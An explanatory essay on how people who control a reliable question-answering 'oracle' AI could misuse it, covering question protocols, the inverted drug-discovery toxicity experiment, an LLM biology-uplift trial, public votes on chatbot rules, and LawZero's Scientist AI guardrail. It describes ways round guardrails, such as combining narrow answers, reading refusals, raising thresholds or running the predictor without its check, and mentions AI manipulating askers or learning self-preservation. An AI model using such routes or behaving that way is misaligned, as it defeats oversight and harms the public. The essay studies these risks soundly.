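# How a reliable oracle AI could be misused by the people who direct it

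## What an oracle AI is, and how a reliable one can be misused

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Any further effects come from people acting on its answers. The idea belongs to the study of how humans might keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. *Oracle AI*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, describes it as a proposed solution to the alignment problem (the problem of building AI whose aims match those of its makers), apparently originated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

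In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives two reasons for building an oracle first. Its makers could give it a fairly simple goal, which is to answer truthfully and without manipulation while having little other effect on the world. They could also cut it off from everything except the channel through which it answers, which they could hardly do with a machine built to act in the world. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had examined the approach in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

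Most writing on that danger is about the machine itself. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes an old objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argues that a system must steer its own search for knowledge to find superhuman answers, so nobody can get those answers without also building a powerful goal-seeker. Even if engineers solve this problem and build a system that gives true answers and has no aims of its own, the people who run it will still have aims. Misuse here means harmful use by people of a system that works as its makers intended. The operator is the person or body that runs the system and decides how it may be used.

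### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom compares the oracle with two other types of system, the genie and the sovereign. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts in the world without waiting for commands, possibly over very long periods. If a town's river flooded, an oracle could be asked for a flood wall design and would return one with an estimate of the cost. A genie would build the wall when the mayor ordered it. A sovereign in charge of the town's welfare might build the wall, move the town, or do something nobody in the town had thought of.

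The types are not fully separate. Someone who wants a genie but has only an oracle can ask it for the easiest way to get a command carried out, and Bostrom points out that the answer could be step-by-step instructions or even the source code for a genie. Restricting a machine to answering questions therefore limits what it does by itself, but does much less to limit what its users can do with the answers. People still have to act on an answer, and the amount of work this takes varies enormously. A construction firm needs a couple of years to build a flood wall, while someone can use a password within seconds of reading it.

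If the only concern is control over the machine, Bostrom ranks oracles as safer than genies, and genies as safer than sovereigns. This ranking no longer holds once misuse is considered, because oracles and genies both give enormous power to whoever controls them, whereas a sovereign could in principle be built to give no person or group special influence and to resist anyone who tried to change its purpose. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer, made the same point in the discussion under *Superintelligence 15*. He imagined a narcissistic and aggressive man in charge of the oracle, noted that history has many examples of such men, and concluded that there is a case for some machine autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

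This argument for sovereigns is weaker than it seems. A sovereign with the wrong purpose would resist correction as firmly as corruption, and the attraction of an oracle was that humans would not have to trust a machine's judgement about what to do. The comparison does show that nobody can judge an oracle's safety without knowing who controls it and under what constraints.

### Misuse of an oracle that works

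In a short passage on page 148 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that even an oracle that works exactly as intended carries a risk of misuse. It would be a source of immense power and could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. That power might be illegitimate, and the operator might not use it for the common good. Using an oracle could also be extremely dangerous for the operator herself, a risk he considers subtler but no less important. For both reasons, he thinks much could depend on the protocol, meaning which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report and spread the answers.

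Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already warned in *Thinking inside the box* that the first group to have such a system would have immense power. Both statements concern an oracle with superhuman ability across all fields, and neither follows for a weaker one. To gain this power, the operator must also have the means to act on the oracle's answers. She also needs an informational advantage, which is what someone gains by knowing an answer that others do not have, or by knowing it before them. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle for arithmetic, but it gives its owner no power over anybody because everyone else has one too.

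Bostrom leaves the danger to the operator for a later chapter. It could arise, for example, when the operator asks too narrow a question. A ruler asks for the fastest way to end a rebellion, receives a correct answer and acts on it, without having asked what the country would look like ten years later. The order of questions also matters. Someone who asks about consequences first may decide that she does not want the method, but once she has learned it, she cannot unlearn it. Asking for a full forecast each time would help only in part. *Superintelligence 15* points out, about machines that describe a plan's results in advance, that the future is very large and a conversation is short, so any description must leave most things out. The omitted details may include the one that would have changed the operator's mind.

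Bostrom also raises the possibility of an oracle that refuses to answer whenever it predicts that answering would have consequences that are catastrophic by some rough criteria. A guardrail, meaning a check that withholds answers too likely to cause harm, protects against careless askers and outsiders. It is weaker against an operator, because in most arrangements the operator or one of its employees writes the criteria and can switch the check off.

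### Three decisions and two kinds of question

Control over an oracle consists of three decisions: who may ask questions, what they may ask, and who receives the answers and in what form. Bostrom's protocol covers the last two. The decision about who may ask comes before both, and it is easy to overlook in a thought experiment that assumes a single operator from the start.

Suppose a government has an oracle that forecasts harvests accurately. If only the ministry of agriculture may ask it questions, farmers and opposition parties must take the ministry's word for what it learned. If officials may ask anything, they can ask which districts would be too hungry to resist a change in the constitution. If only the ministry receives the answers, it can publish the true national average, which looks tolerable, and withhold the regional figures, which show that two provinces will run out of food.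 An independent test of the oracle's accuracy would not detect this misuse, because every answer and every published figure is correct.

Two kinds of question to an oracle matter for misuse. A prediction question is about what would happen if something were the case, such as "What would happen if the port closed for a month?" A problem question is about how to achieve something, such as "How can we close the port for a month without anyone tracing it to us?" Someone who asks a prediction question already has an option in mind and learns its consequences, whereas someone who asks a problem question gets the option itself, which may be one that no human would have found. It therefore seems natural to treat prediction questions as safer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules for what people should ask as early as 2012.

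An operator can find a solution by asking for enough predictions. If she wants the port closed, she can list a thousand ways to do it, ask for the consequences of each, and choose the one with the best result. She has then answered a problem question without asking one. The number of possible plans protects everyone else, because a plan with ten steps and ten choices at each step has 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, variants, which is too many to type in as questions. A limit on the number of questions would therefore help somewhat. So would a query log, a record of who asked what, when and for what stated reason, because this kind of search produces many near-identical entries. Both measures rely on the search being slow and looking unusual. Once software generates the options and submits them automatically, the search is fast, and in some trades it is the ordinary way of working.

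### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

Drug discovery is one of those trades. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, was asked to speak at a conference about the dual-use risks of its field, meaning the ways a beneficial technology can also be used for harm (Tech Brew, *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find*, 2022). The conference, Spiez CONVERGENCE, is held in Switzerland every two years and covers trends in biology and chemistry that might threaten national security. To have something concrete to show, the company's researchers ran an experiment on their own software, which they then described with colleagues in the commentary *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi et al., 2022).

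The software normally generated candidate molecules and scored them lower if it predicted they would be toxic. The researchers reversed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. In under six hours they had about 40,000 candidates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational methods in cancer research, reports that some were existing chemical-warfare agents and others were new structures with higher predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, the lead author, found the experience surreal mainly because it was so familiar. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

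The software was not a general oracle, but it fits the relevant part of the definition because it only returned a list. It also shows how prediction can become problem-solving. How toxic a given molecule would be is a prediction question, and drug companies have good reason to want an accurate answer. If someone repeats that question over thousands of generated molecules and keeps the most toxic instead of the least, the result answers a problem question that no drug company would ask. Better predictions help the search for safe molecules and the search for toxic ones equally. The engineers could not have removed the harmful use by making the predictions worse without also harming patients, because a model that can't recognise toxicity can't help anyone avoid it.

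The researchers ran the experiment before their commentary appeared in March 2022, using a specialised tool of that time, and some reports have overstated the results. Tech Brew wrote of 40,000 "toxic molecules", but nobody made or tested any of them, so their toxicity is only the model's prediction. To turn a candidate into a weapon, someone would still need the materials, equipment and skill to produce it, and then a way to use it. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from King's College London, where the commentary's co-author Filippa Lentzos worked, described the study as a thought experiment that had turned into a computational proof and as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. The review in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* states more exactly that the study demonstrated how easily people can redirect such a system and how productive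 the redirected search is, but left open whether the particular molecules were dangerous.

The people who asked were entitled to use the software, and no restriction on what they could ask stopped them. The only restraint came at the last of the three decisions, when the researchers withheld the operational details from publication. That worked because they were conducting a warning exercise and wanted to keep the details from being misused.

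### How much an answer helps someone who cannot do the work

One large experiment has measured part of the gap between having a list and getting a result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had internet access, and the other also had the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

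Only four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but this difference was also not statistically significant in the full sample. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLM access raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success.

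This result does not prove that such answers are harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Participants with LLMs also got further through the work even when they did not finish, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. However, the tasks were separate exercises, and some were simpler than their real counterparts, so success in the trial would not have shown that a participant could carry out a whole project.

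More important for the question of oracles, the models in the trial were unreliable. On one task, which depended on analysing genetic sequences, they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices had trouble getting correct answers out of them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question, while trained researchers can do both. If so, the trial is weak evidence about what an expert with a well-equipped laboratory, such as Urbina's team, could do with these models. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The results suggest that answers alone did not turn beginners into virologists in 2025, and that the benefit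 of an answer depends heavily on who receives it.

### How far today's systems resemble oracles

Present-day chatbots resemble oracles in that a person asks a question and the system answers it. But many of the same models now also act, for instance by running code, operating other software or working through long tasks with little supervision, so they are partly genies in Bostrom's sense. Unlike a reliable oracle, they also often give wrong answers, as the novices in the laboratory found out.

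Joel Brenner, a lawyer and former intelligence official now at MIT, complains that much discussion treats AI as a single thing, like a great oracle on a mountain. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he argues that even the most capable AI will face limits on what it can predict, partly because the data run out, and that it will not rid governments of surprises or replace strategic judgement. If a rival's intentions leave no trace in any data, an oracle will not be able to infer them, and the first group to have one would be less dominant than Bostrom supposed.

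However, smaller advantages remain, and an operator doesn't need an all-knowing oracle to use them. A single-purpose tool generated the molecules in one afternoon. The three decisions don't require superintelligence either. A company that runs a chatbot already decides who gets an account, which requests the system will refuse, and what its answers look like when they reach the reader.

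## The first proposals for deciding what an oracle may be asked

Companies that run chatbots mostly write their own rules about what the chatbots may be asked. In June 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box* in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*, where they considered what rules an oracle project should follow. Most of the paper is about controlling the machine, but a shorter part is about the people who run it and the power they would have.

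Armstrong and his co-authors propose that the project should not ask questions that would give it great power at other people's expense. It should publish its full list of questions before anyone designs the system. It could put questions to a vote and require a very large majority, such as nine-tenths. It could add a caveat to a question, telling the oracle not to answer if the answer would be very disruptive. It should prefer narrow questions whose answers people can check and reverse.

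To test these rules, suppose a finance ministry with a reliable oracle is drafting a tax on the energy that factories use. It wants to know which of the country's 64 industries the tax would ruin, so that it can exempt them or help their workers before parliament votes. The tax would ruin only glassmaking, but nobody knows this yet. The ministry means well, and its question seems to be exactly the kind an oracle is for.

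### How a true answer can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious.

In the tax example, the damage could start within hours. If the ministry publishes the answer, banks may stop lending to glassmakers and skilled workers may look for other jobs, so some firms could close even if parliament later rejects the tax. If the ministry keeps it secret, an official can sell his shares in glass companies, or the minister can offer their owners an exemption in return for political support.

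Secrecy can also hurt people who never deal with the ministry. A market can fail when one party may know something that the others don't. Bostrom's example is the used-car trade, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price for either, and owners of good cars then decline to sell. Investors who suspect that officials know which of the 64 industries is doomed have the same reason to offer less for shares in all of them.

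Telling everyone removes that problem but creates another. Some markets and policies work only while everyone is equally ignorant, and Bostrom calls the risk of ending that ignorance an unveiling hazard. Manufacturers who don't know which of them the tax will hurt have a selfish reason to support a compensation fund. Once they all know it will hurt the glassmakers, the other 63 industries lose that reason, because they would be paying for somebody else's misfortune. Bostrom also cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who argued that intense social conflict would follow if people could know in advance that a policy would harm them.

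These harms do not make silence the right choice. Bostrom does not try to measure how common or serious they are, and he accepts that the benefits of information may be so much larger that it is often best to ignore the hazard. When partial information causes the harm, the remedy may be to release more. For instance, the ministry could publish its answer together with a compensation plan. Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Here, silence would spare the ministry some embarrassment while glassmakers kept investing in furnaces they would soon have to abandon.

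### A promise about power, and a published list

If a project promises not to seek power at other people's expense, somebody has to judge which questions would give it that power. The ministry's question is fairly innocent if the whole country will see the answer, but much less so if only the minister will. So the promise has to cover who receives the answer as well as what people ask.

The wording of a question matters too. "Which industries would the tax ruin?" is a prediction question. So is "Which industries could the tax ruin without making the government lose the next election?", but its answer would identify people who lack the political power to fight back. "What tax would raise the same money and ruin nobody?" is a problem question, though it is the only one of the three that aims to avoid harm. A rule that allowed prediction questions and banned problem questions would therefore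 allow the second question and ban the third.

Even the innocent version leaves "ruin" undefined. If an industry counts as ruined only when every firm in it has closed, the oracle can truthfully answer that the tax would ruin no industry, even though nine glassworks in ten would shut. The ministry drafts the question, so it can choose a definition that produces a reassuring answer. Glassmakers would probably spot the trick, but only if they could see the question.

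Publishing the list would give them that chance. It is better to publish it before the design work starts, when the project's members don't yet know which questions will be most valuable to them and outsiders can still object to the whole project. Once the oracle exists, members will be much more tempted to add a profitable question, and objectors will have less bargaining power.

A public list also has drawbacks. Bostrom mentions a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged members from voicing dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. An official who privately thinks the tax is a mistake might hesitate to put "Which industries will our tax ruin?" on a list that journalists will read. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which merely pointing to a potent idea raises the risk, because it saves someone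 who wants to do harm from searching through countless possibilities. This hardly matters for the tax, but if a project studied the weak points of power grids, its list of questions could be almost as sensitive as some of the answers.

A fixed list also makes it hard to ask follow-up questions, which depend on earlier answers. If the oracle says that the tax would ruin glassmaking, the ministry will want to know whether a lower rate would save it, but if the answer is brewing, a different follow-up would be useful. Even if every question has only two possible answers, a project that wants to ask ten in a row, choosing each based on the earlier answers, must publish 1,023 questions to cover every path. The project would also need a way to add questions about unforeseen events, such as a war or an epidemic, and any emergency procedure gives the operator a way around the list.

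Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that this kind of commitment assumes the project is not secret, and that competition rewards those who skip precautions. If a neighbouring country has its own oracle and publishes nothing, its exporters could learn that the glassmakers are about to fail and take their customers while the careful ministry is still consulting.

Arthur Kantrowitz, whose essay "The Weapon of Openness" Bostrom quotes, argued, however, that openness in peacetime makes a country stronger, even militarily, and even when its rivals don't reciprocate. But he was writing about national security and technology in general. His argument is harder to make for an oracle, because a single answer might be worth a great deal to whoever acts on it first.

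### What a nine-tenths vote would and would not protect

A vote means that the operator no longer decides which questions are acceptable, and a nine-tenths threshold is meant to ensure that very few people object. But the threshold also sets how large a minority must be to block a question, and the others can ignore any smaller minority.

Suppose that households dependent on glassmaking make up 4% of voters. The other 96% could easily clear the threshold to approve the question "How far can we raise the tax on glassmaking before the owners leave the country?" But households that depend on other heavy users of energy, say 11% of voters, could block the ministry's original question because they don't want anyone to know who would lose. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because it would have to be above 96% for the glassmaking households to block a question on their own, and then any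 other 4% of voters could block any question too.

Another problem is deciding who votes. If only the citizens of one country vote, nine-tenths of them may approve a question about how to ruin a foreign industry. If everyone affected votes, someone must first decide who is affected, which in the tax example is what the ministry wants to ask the oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom leave aside these questions of institutional design.

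Researchers have since tried asking the public what general rules chatbots should follow when they answer, though not how they should handle individual questions. Konya, Schirch and Irwin (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, ran three trials with the US public on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants discussed each subject in large online dialogues, and software identified points that people who otherwise disagreed could agree on. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, helped turn those points into draft clauses, which experts and the public refined before a final vote.

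Overall support for the resulting guidelines was between 75% and 81%, and it was at least 70–75% in every group that the researchers compared by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. That is high for divisive subjects, but none of the three sets of guidelines would have passed a nine-tenths vote. An uncontroversial question might get more support than guidelines on vaccines. Still, the trials suggest that a nine-tenths rule would mostly work as a ban on contested subjects, even when the organisers have worked hard to find common ground.

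Konya and colleagues also report that the process can run in two weeks with more than 1,500 participants for about $10,000. A ministry could run it for one important question, but not before every follow-up. In practice, the public would have to approve categories of questions, and officials would decide which category each new question belonged to.

Their work was part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, in which ten teams tried out ways of consulting the public. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on the programme, credits the teams with genuinely trying to involve groups who had traditionally had no part in creating AI models. The methods it lists include chatbots that asked follow-up questions and AI moderation of focus groups. These methods make it easier to consult more people, but they put an AI system between the participants and the record of what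 they want. If the same company runs that system and the oracle, the company has some influence over the vote that is supposed to restrain it.

A different way of counting votes gives more protection to minorities. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers, from the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic, then used the results to train a language model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying together the groups' rates of agreement:

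GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Here *s* is the statement, and GAC stands for group-aware consensus, a score from 0 to 1. If the glassmakers counted as one group and everyone else as another, the question about squeezing the glassmakers would win 96% of a simple vote but score 1 × 0 = 0. The method is meant to help protect against what Huang and colleagues call the "tyranny of the majority".

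This kind of protection depends on the software finding the right groups, and it found only two in the whole sample. A community that makes up 4% of the population would have about 40 people in a sample of that size, and they would probably be placed in a larger group unless they also voted alike on many other matters. The formula also has the opposite weakness, because it gives every group the software does find something close to a veto. A useful question with 95% agreement in each group scores about 0.90 if there are two groups, but only about 0.60 if there are ten.

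The organisers of such a vote keep considerable influence. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. They removed duplicates, offensive statements and rules that their training method could not implement, which left 275 statements. They then accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's rules. The effective cut-off was 0.723, a score that a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in each of two groups.

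The researchers disclose these choices and give sensible reasons for them. For example, they matched the number of ideas partly to reduce the risk that training would fail, and they thought their opening statements had probably not changed the outcome much. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier pilot without that filter had produced poor data. But a less scrupulous organiser could use the same steps to exclude questions or voters they found inconvenient.

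The vote changed how the model answered. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public's rules tended to reframe the matter positively where a model trained on Anthropic's rules might refuse. It also showed less social bias on the researchers' tests and performed equally well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its rules, so they could show only that its behaviour had moved in the direction the public wanted. A positive answer also isn't necessarily more useful. A glassworker who asks whether the tax will close her factory might prefer a refusal to an encouraging paragraph about retraining, because she would at least know that something was missing.

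### What a refusal reveals

The remaining safeguards operate after someone asks the question. In the 2012 proposal, the caveat is part of the question, so it works only if the person asking includes it. Two years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a refusing oracle with the condition built in and "catastrophic" as the standard. Later designs such as Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own, develop this idea into a guardrail.

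The difference between "very disruptive" and "catastrophic" matters to the glassmakers. The collapse of their industry would devastate a few towns without being a catastrophe for the country, so Bostrom's oracle would presumably answer the ministry. A stricter caveat that counted the damage to those towns might block the answer, even when the ministry wants it in order to prevent that damage. To apply either test properly, the oracle would have to predict who will hear the answer and what they will do with it, which is harder than working out the effects of a tax.

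A refusal is also informative. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. If the ministry asks about its 64 industries one at a time and receives 63 reassuring answers and one refusal, it can infer the answer the oracle withheld. If it asks about all of them in a single question and the oracle refuses, investors who learn that the answer contains something very disruptive could sell shares in all 64.

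How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the oracle refuses for other reasons. Suppose the ministry asks about an industry with a 10% chance of ruin, and the oracle always refuses when the true answer is ruin and refuses 5% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the oracle would refuse 100 times because of ruin and 45 times for other reasons, so a refusal raises the probability of ruin from 10% to about 69%. The oracle could hide more by refusing at random half of the time when the answer isn't ruin. It would then refuse 450 times for other reasons, and a refusal would raise the probability of ruin to only about 18%. But the ministry would lose half of its useful answers.

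The ministry could keep refusals confidential instead. That would prevent a panic, but only officials would then know that the oracle had refused to discuss glassmaking, and they could trade on that knowledge as easily as on an answer. An oracle that withholds harmful answers therefore also has to consider the consequences of refusing, and sometimes answering and refusing will both be disruptive.

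### Small answers that add up

The preference for narrow questions has clear advantages. Accountants can use a glassmaker's invoices to check an answer about how much the tax would add to its energy bill. Nobody can fully check a prediction that the tax will ruin glassmaking without introducing the tax and waiting. Parliament could repeal the tax afterwards, but a glassworks that has closed and dismissed its staff may never reopen.

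In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a related suggestion for oracles that people don't fully trust. They can ask for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, or check a random sample of answers when checking all of them is impractical. These methods guard mainly against wrong answers. They do little to stop an operator from misusing correct ones, and such an operator may even welcome them, since she also wants to be sure the answers are right.

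People can also combine narrow answers to work out a broad one. Suppose voters reject the question of which industries the tax would ruin, but approve three technical questions about each industry. The oracle replies that the tax would raise glassmakers' costs by 9% of sales, that they could pass on a third of this to their customers, and that their profit margin is 4% of sales. Glassmakers would bear the remaining cost of 6% of sales, which would turn their 4% profit into a 2% loss. Anyone could repeat this calculation in a spreadsheet for the other 63 industries and learn most of the answer to the rejected question.

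If the approved questions allow only yes-or-no answers, the ministry needs very few of them to find the industry that the tax would hurt most. Given an alphabetical list of 64 industries, it can ask whether that industry is among the first 32, then whether it is in the first half of the remaining 32, and so on, until six answers identify it. In Bostrom's more alarming version, someone extracts the program code for a genie by asking whether the symbol at each position in turn is a zero, although each answer would be worthless by itself.

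A caveat or refusal rule applied to one question at a time will miss what the answers reveal in combination. Bostrom suggests resetting the oracle after each answer to keep it from manipulating people into asking easier questions. That would make this problem worse unless someone gave the oracle a record of its earlier answers. A published list of questions helps more, because reviewers can consider what all the answers would reveal together. A query log allows the same check later, when the project has departed from its list.

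But even a careful reviewer can't see what the person asking already knows. The tax authority has the glassmakers' accounts, and its economists may have a good estimate of how much of the cost customers would accept. The ministry then only needs to ask the oracle for the rise in energy costs, and voters would have little reason to object to that question.

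## Scientist AI: a safety case that leaves human misuse out

A human reviewer who decides whether an oracle may answer a question has to guess what people will do with the answer. In a design called Scientist AI, the oracle itself estimates the probability that the answer will lead to harm, and surrounding software withholds the answer if that probability is too high. The design comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that such a system would be unlikely to develop dangerous aims of its own.

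Scientist AI is a response to the way companies train chatbots. A chatbot first learns to imitate text that people wrote, and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio and his co-authors think the first step can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can teach it to influence people instead of informing them.

### How the predictor learns

In LawZero's design, software first rewrites the training text so that most sentences become records of who claimed what, where and when. In an example from the 2026 paper, the Flat Earth Society claims on a web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and the rewritten text records only that the society made this claim in 2025. The designers reserve the plain form, "X is true", for direct measurements, the output of computer programs, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system must work out.

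The predictor then learns by explaining the records. When someone has claimed X, it must consider the truth of X as one possible reason for the claim. If many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. If a drug really does lower blood pressure, that one fact explains trial results, patients' reports and doctors' articles, so the predictor should come to favor it over a separate explanation for each.

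The predictor takes a context and a statement and gives the probability that the statement is true in that context. Its designers define the correct answer as the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one starts with a very broad set of theories, halves a theory's starting weight for each extra bit of length, and then reweights all the theories by how well they explain the data. The prediction is a weighted average over the theories that remain plausible. If theories with 80% of the weight imply no risk of an accident and the others imply a 5% risk, the predictor should report 1%.

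During training, the developers never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the developers kept whichever version of the predictor had the best record after release, they could select one whose alarming forecasts cause the events they predict. LawZero's rule forbids choosing versions this way. The bank's failure may enter a later dataset as a historical event, but it can't count for or against the version that made the forecast. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance and call a predictor trained this way "disinterested". The predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause, and the guardrail depends on those forecasts.

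### What the 2026 argument covers

If training worked perfectly, the predictor would match the posterior exactly. Real training stops short of that, so the developers might end up with an imperfect predictor whose errors happen to hide a serious danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely. To bring about a difficult harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many separate questions, in a way that was consistent from one to the next. Few of the possible patterns of error have this structure, and nothing in the training pushes the predictor towards one that does. Their main theorem puts this as an upper limit:

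P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The safety case groups predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

The inequality follows almost immediately from these definitions. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users before a particular disaster occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The paper calls the 1% illustrative, and its theorem does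 not assume independence. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation would be likely to miss it with all 100 users. Researchers could disprove the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but the paper acknowledges that a search that found none would not prove it.

Even if the argument is right, it concerns only aims that arise within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude people who intentionally use an honest predictor to do harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, states the same limit. A mathematical paper can reasonably leave misuse to other work, but this means the argument addresses none of the danger from people who would misuse a reliable oracle.

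The safety case also leaves aside the possibility that someone rigs the data or the starting weights so that an honest calculation leads to harm. The operator is well placed to do this. For instance, a government could omit records of past police abuses, and an honest predictor would then underestimate the danger of giving the police more power.

### The guardrail rule

Bengio and colleagues do not intend to release the predictor's answers unchecked, and they give misuse as a reason. Before each release, the guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event H if the system gives the answer with the probability if it does not. It withholds the answer when

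logit P(H | answer) − logit P(H | no answer) ≥ α

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that people choose. The comparison counts only harm that the answer would cause. For example, if someone asks about an antidote, a poisoning has probably already happened, but withholding the answer would not undo it.

Suppose an interior ministry wants to stop a general strike and asks which of the 40 organisers it would have to arrest for the strike to collapse. The designers have defined H as the government staying in office after losing the next election. The predictor puts the probability of H at 0.1% if the system withholds the answer and 1% if it answers:

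logit(0.01) = ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60

logit(0.001) = ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.91

The difference is about 2.3, so the system withholds the names if α = 2 and releases them if α = 3. A threshold of 2 allows any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 7.4, and a threshold of 3 allows any that multiplies them by less than about 20.

Because the rule compares odds, it can block a small increase in the probability of a rare harm and allow a much larger increase in the probability of a likely one. An answer that raises the probability of H from one in a million to one in 100,000 also scores about 2.3, so the system withholds it at α = 2. An answer that raises it from 20% to 60% scores only about 1.8, so the system releases it.

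The 2025 paper's simpler test withholds an answer if the estimated probability of harm is above a fixed level. With a limit of 10%, that test would block the second answer and allow the first. But it could also block advice to a mediator that would reduce the risk of harm from 60% to 20%, because 20% is above the limit. The 2026 rule would release that advice, since it never withholds an answer that makes harm less likely. An operator could apply both tests, with an exception for answers that reduce the risk, but would then have to choose two thresholds.

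### What the rule leaves to people

The mathematics does not determine whether α should be 2 or 3. Bengio and colleagues say only that the designers should choose α conservatively, to allow for errors in the estimates. If the ministry controls the setting, it can raise α from 2 to 3 and get its list of organisers. The predictor would be just as honest and would give the same estimate of the harm.

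The definition of harm matters even more. According to the paper, people should choose it because the choice is normative, and the paper does not try to settle which definition is right. One of its examples of harm is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, so the rule could in principle protect the public from the operator. But someone has to choose that definition, and the ministry would probably prefer a different one.

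If the ministry defined H as a long shutdown of the country's ports, the arrests would make H less likely, and the guardrail would release the names at any threshold. A union that asked how to continue the strike after its leaders' arrest would probably get no answer, because the answer would make a shutdown more likely. The guardrail would help the government and obstruct the strikers even if all its predictions were accurate.

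In the 2025 version, the guardrail considers several plausible readings of a safety rule and can block an answer that would be harmful under any one of them. This makes vague wording harder to exploit, but it does little against a clear definition of harm that leaves out the people the operator intends to hurt.

The operator may also be able to bypass the check. The predictor returns a probability for every question, and a separate program, the guardrail, blocks or releases each answer. Anyone who can run the predictor without the guardrail gets every answer. In an April 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could just remove the guardrail. A government minister with less extreme aims could do the same.

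The 2026 paper requires explicit, audited criteria for every choice the surrounding software makes, but it doesn't specify who should do the auditing. An auditor employed by the ministry could truthfully certify that the software had followed the ministry's criteria.

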